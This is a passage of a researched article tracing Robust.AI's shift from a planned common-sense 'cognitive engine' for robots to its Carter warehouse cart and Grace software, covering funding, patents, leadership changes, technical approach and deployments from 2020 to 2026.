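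In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that leading language models had improved partly because their developers let them write and run ordinary computer code, which is symbolic. That is a fair point about arithmetic and puzzles, where a program can carry out the exact steps needed. It is weaker support for the cognitive engine, because a robot does not learn what a living room usually contains by running code.

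More recently, in *The Myth Buster*, an article on Robust.AI's website, Brooks complains that language models "don't know what's true" and need grounding in reality. A robot's cameras and motors might provide some of that grounding, as he had argued since the 1980s, and they could do so with or without a database of explicit facts.

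## From cognitive engine to warehouse cart, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020, four months after Christensen's prototype was due, Robust.AI announced a $15 million Series A led by JAZZ Venture Partners. The Robot Report listed Playground Global, Liquid2, Fontinalis, Mark Leslie and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as returning investors, and Esther Dyson, Steve Blank and Tim O'Reilly among the individual backers. The round brought the company's total funding to $22.5 million.

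Robust.AI still promised "the world's first industrial-grade cognitive engine for robots". Brooks predicted that most robotics companies would find the product irresistible, so robot makers were still the intended customers. The company planned to spend the money on its platform, first partnerships and hiring. It did not name a customer or mention a prototype.

### A robot for the pandemic

By then Robust.AI had been designing its own robot for at least five months. According to IPqwery's *Robust AI, Inc*, a list of the company's patents and trademarks, it applied on May 6, 2020, to register its name for software that included a cognitive engine for robots in changing surroundings. Two days later it filed provisional patent applications for a cleaning robot and for a way of moving around people.

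Winn says the Covid-19 pandemic led the founders to turn to robots that could disinfect surfaces. Robust.AI's patent application *Cleaning robot* (2021) describes a machine that builds a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, drives up to a chosen surface and holds an ultraviolet lamp near it. Ultraviolet light kills germs but can injure people, and the inventors complained that existing systems often required everyone to leave the room. They wanted theirs to work with people around. The companion application describes a robot that predicts where a nearby person will walk and changes its route if their paths would cross.

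The founders were now designing a complete machine with one job instead of a layer for other companies' robots. They may have seen it as a first use for the engine, or simply as something they could sell quickly in a pandemic. They did not mention disinfection when they announced the Series A.

An unsigned online profile of Jules gives a different account, in which the original plan centered on construction and Jules abandoned it for logistics when the pandemic closed building sites. The profile is a weak source, since it calls the $22.5 million a seed round and leaves out disinfection, even though Jules worked on that project. Trea's *Anthony Sean Jules*, a list of the patents that name him, includes an application for an "ultraviolet end effector", the tool that carries the lamp.

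The two accounts are consistent if the company went from construction to disinfection and then to warehouses. Christensen had named construction among the likely markets in 2019, so the founders plausibly settled on it before the pandemic. Robust.AI filed the full versions of its cleaning patents in March 2021 and its first application for a robotic cart on November 30 of that year, but the two projects may have overlapped. According to the profile, Jules spent 18 months before the launch researching warehouse workers, through conversations and a diary study of 120 of them. The cart was announced in June 2022, so that work began around the end of 2020.

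### Changes of leadership

Marcus was still chief executive when the company announced the Series A. According to the profile of Jules, he was promoted to chief executive in July 2021, but Robust.AI announced that he "moves into the role of CEO" almost a year later, in *Robust.AI Unveils Software Suite Grace & Hardware Product Carter* (2022). The patents are consistent with the earlier date. Marcus is listed as an inventor of the cleaning robot but not in the cart applications, although that shows only that he did not help invent the cart.

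Robust.AI did not mention Marcus in the 2022 announcement, so it did not explain the change or describe any later role for him. Amer, whose earlier work on machine common sense was also close to the founding idea, was still an inventor on two patent applications the company filed in November 2022. By April 2025, Trea listed new patents in Amer's name that belonged to another company, Claryo, which suggests he had left Robust.AI.

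The public description of the company changed more slowly than its work. In September 2021, Lex Fridman still opened his podcast interview with Brooks by introducing Robust.AI as a company "whose mission is to teach robots common sense".

Robust.AI explained its next change of chief executive much more openly. In August 2026 it replaced Jules with Marin Tchakarov, who had run two other robotics companies, Kindred Systems and Fox Robotics, before larger firms bought them. Jules became chief innovation officer. Brooks, still chief technology officer, explained in Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* (2026) that he and Jules were technical people who spent their free time on technical problems, and that the board wanted a chief executive who would spend it on customers.

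### Grace and Carter

Robust.AI announced its first products, Grace and Carter, on June 21, 2022. Grace was software for coordinating people and robots in a warehouse. It used cameras to map the building, track a robot's position and recognize people and objects. Managers could use it to change a whole fleet's tasks without writing code. Carter was a robotic cart, which the company still called a "hardware product concept". The announcement does not contain the words "cognitive engine" or "common sense".

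Carter is an autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled robot that finds its own way through a workplace, and it has no arm. Brooks told Om Malik in the interview *iRobot Founder* that people do the picking because human hands are so much better than anything else. The cart goes to the right shelf, helps the worker find the item and carries the finished orders away. Workers in such warehouses typically walk 30,000 steps a day, and Carter saves them trips such as a 400-foot walk with a heavy load.

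A worker can take over at any moment by grabbing the handlebar. Sensors in the bar measure the direction of the push and the motors add force, so the worker can move a loaded cart with one hand. Brooks had long been interested in this kind of direct interaction with robots. At Rethink Robotics, people had taught the robots by showing them what to do.

| | Plan in June 2019 | Grace and Carter in June 2022 |
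|---|---|---|
| Product | Decision-making software | Fleet software and a cart |
| Market | Undecided, with construction, manufacturing and last-mile delivery as candidates | Warehouses, with other industries later |
| Generality | Many kinds of robot in any changeable setting | Any workflow in a warehouse |
| Customer | Companies that make robots | Companies that run warehouses |

The change of product casts doubt on Christensen's assumption that Robust.AI could leave navigation and gripping to others and supply only the reasoning. While developing Grace, the company concluded that existing AMRs were too slow to build, deploy and adopt for many jobs. If that is right, better reasoning alone would not have made those robots useful, because much of the difficulty lay in the machines and in how people worked with them.

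Warehouse managers could also judge the product more easily because they could count orders, whereas a robot maker would have had to estimate how much a cognitive engine improved its machines. By April 2025, Robust.AI was renting out Carter as a service, and customers began paying only after the robots met agreed performance targets, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robust.AI Expands Carter's Collaborative Robotics Capabilities* (2025). Meeting those targets was a much more demanding test than anything in the launch coverage, though itDID not test a theory of intelligence, only picking speed.

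Brooks may also have learned from Rethink, which lost $150 million of its investors' money. He told Fridman that he had wanted to sell $3,000 robots to businesses that would never otherwise buy one. Rethink's first robot cost $25,000, and the likely buyers were factories that already used robot arms and expected Rethink's robot to be as precise. With Carter, Robust.AI targeted businesses without robots. The company pointed out in 2022 that more than 80% of warehouses had no automation.

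Warehouses are an easier setting than most of the settings the founders discussed in 2019. The floors are flat, the shelves have addresses and the staff can be trained. But warehouses are busier and less predictable than the fenced-off areas where older industrial robots worked. In a 2023 conversation published by EY, Brooks said he still hoped to see similar carts in grocery stores, hospitals and homes. By November 2026, Winn reported, Carter was working in warehouses and on factory floors, and manufacturing had been on Christensen's original list.

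### How much of the hybrid approach survived

Brooks gave the fullest public account of Carter's software in September 2025, in the slides for a talk called *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*. His list of the AI methods that Robust.AI uses has 13 entries. Some are decades old, such as control theory, geometric path planning, Kalman filters (which combine noisy measurements into a running estimate of, for example, a robot's position) and behavior-based systems, Brooks's own contribution from the 1980s. Others depend on neural networks, including image labeling and improved depth perception from pairs of cameras. One entry reads "Humungous #s of GPUs" (graphics processors).

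The list includes neither symbolic reasoning nor common-sense knowledge. It mixes classical and neural methods, but that mixture alone is not the hybrid approach of 2019. A Kalman filter, for example, does arithmetic on measurements and contains no facts about beds or kitchens. Many robots combined such methods before Robust.AI existed, and many still do.

A diagram in the same slides comes closer to the founding idea. Its bottom layer reacts quickly to what the sensors detect. Above that, planning programs carry out tasks, and a further layer divides the work into missions and recovers from failures. Beside these layers, Brooks drew what he called an "ontological mess of knowledge", which contains maps, geometry, simple physics and categories learned by neural networks, along with types of situation and object and "rules for handling them". Explicit rules that use a neural network's labels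 fit the definition of a hybrid. They are also a change for Brooks, who in 1990 thought it was a mistake to require perception to produce named objects.

He described some of the resulting behavior to Malik. Carter keeps away from ladders because hitting one with someone on it would be disastrous. If a person is in the aisle, the cart waits for them to move or tries to go around them. If a pallet blocks the aisle, waiting is pointless, so the cart turns back and reports the blockage to the central system. Brooks called this "simple intelligence".

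Carter is acting here on the common-sense knowledge that people, unlike pallets, move out of the way by themselves. In Christensen's example of the bed and the couch, stored knowledge helped the robot identify what it was looking at. In Brooks's account, the cart has already recognized the object and uses the knowledge to choose what to do next, so a rule about ladders does not fix brittle perception.

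The behavior also doesn't require general reasoning. A short table listing the right response to "ladder", "person" and "pallet" could produce it. If a worker had just slid a pallet jack under the pallet, anyone watching would wait a few seconds because the pallet was about to move. A system with general common sense could work this out from what it knew about jacks and workers, whereas the table would need a new row. Brooks's diagram does not show whether Carter's software can combine facts in this way, and he did not claim that it could.

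Some of the company's patents describe more elaborate representations. One application from 2024 covers a "scene graph" of the whole workplace, a structure that typically records objects and the relations between them. It is the kind of explicit representation Marcus wanted, although the application uses it for mapping and planning routes. Another application, from November 2022, lists Amer as first inventor and describes how to teach the system to recognize a new type of object. To supply the large amounts of data that deep learning needs, the software simulates a robot's trips through the building and generates artificial sensor data showing many variants of the object. It then uses the data to produce a recognition model.

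Carter also depends on hardware that the deep learning boom made cheap. It navigates by visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which a robot builds a map from camera images while working out its position on it. Brooks had written an early paper on the problem in 1985, but he told Malik that it was only in the last five years that computers had been fast enough to do it with cameras. In his slides, Brooks credits the processors developed to run neural networks. With these processors, Carter can locate itself to within 5 centimeters ten times a second, and the company mapped 258,000 square feet in three hours. In 2019 Brooks had worried about how much power such computing would need, but on Carter it uses less than the motors and displays.

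He now thinks that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost, so he presented Carter as a product built from already mature capabilities. By that standard, even a cognitive engine demonstrated on schedule in 2020 would not have been dependable before 2030. This is his own rule of thumb, but it fits badly with a plan to license a new kind of reasoning to the whole robotics industry.

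Since then the company has moved further toward data. *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026) said that the company would soon launch a platform that used Carter's records to answer customers' questions about where to put stock or use labor. Jules called the company's records of people and robots working together part of "the world's most valuable dataset for warehouse robotics". Brooks told Heater that the whole company had also pivoted in recent months because of coding agents, AI programs that write software. These agents run on large neural networks, but using them to write code is different from letting a network drive the cart, and Brooks did not say that Carter's own decision-making had changed.

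### Carter at work

DHL Supply Chain, which runs warehouses for other companies, became a partner in February 2024 and was the biggest customer when Malik interviewed Brooks. After a deployment in Las Vegas, Robust.AI reported that Carter had raised the productivity of existing picking work by more than 60% on the first day, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robust.AI expands Carter cobot's capabilities for multi-function warehouse automation*. Two of the system's benefits have little to do with how well a robot reasons. Workers walk less, which probably accounts for much of the gain, and the system can use lights to show them which container an item belongs in. Jules (2025) promoted the lights in a presentation as a way to save time and prevent mistakes.

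Robust.AI has grown slowly and with relatively little money. The startup podcast *Category Visionaries* put its total funding at over $42 million. Brooks told Malik that investors kept asking why he wasn't doing something "sexy". The electronics manufacturer Foxconn became a production partner in May 2025. The company's *Press Releases* page also lists a five-year alliance with DHL in Mexico, announced in December 2025, and a July 2026 agreement to supply 24 carts to two O'Neill Logistics distribution centers.

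On August 17, 2026, Robust.AI announced that it had deployed more than 100 Carters, with Saddle Creek Logistics Services and ShipLab also among its customers. Brooks told Heater that the company had shipped more and planned to put them into service within 30 days. He counts a robot as deployed when customers rely on it enough to call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and so far there had been one such call. The company said deployments were doubling every six months. At that rate it would reach 1,000 carts in about April 2028.
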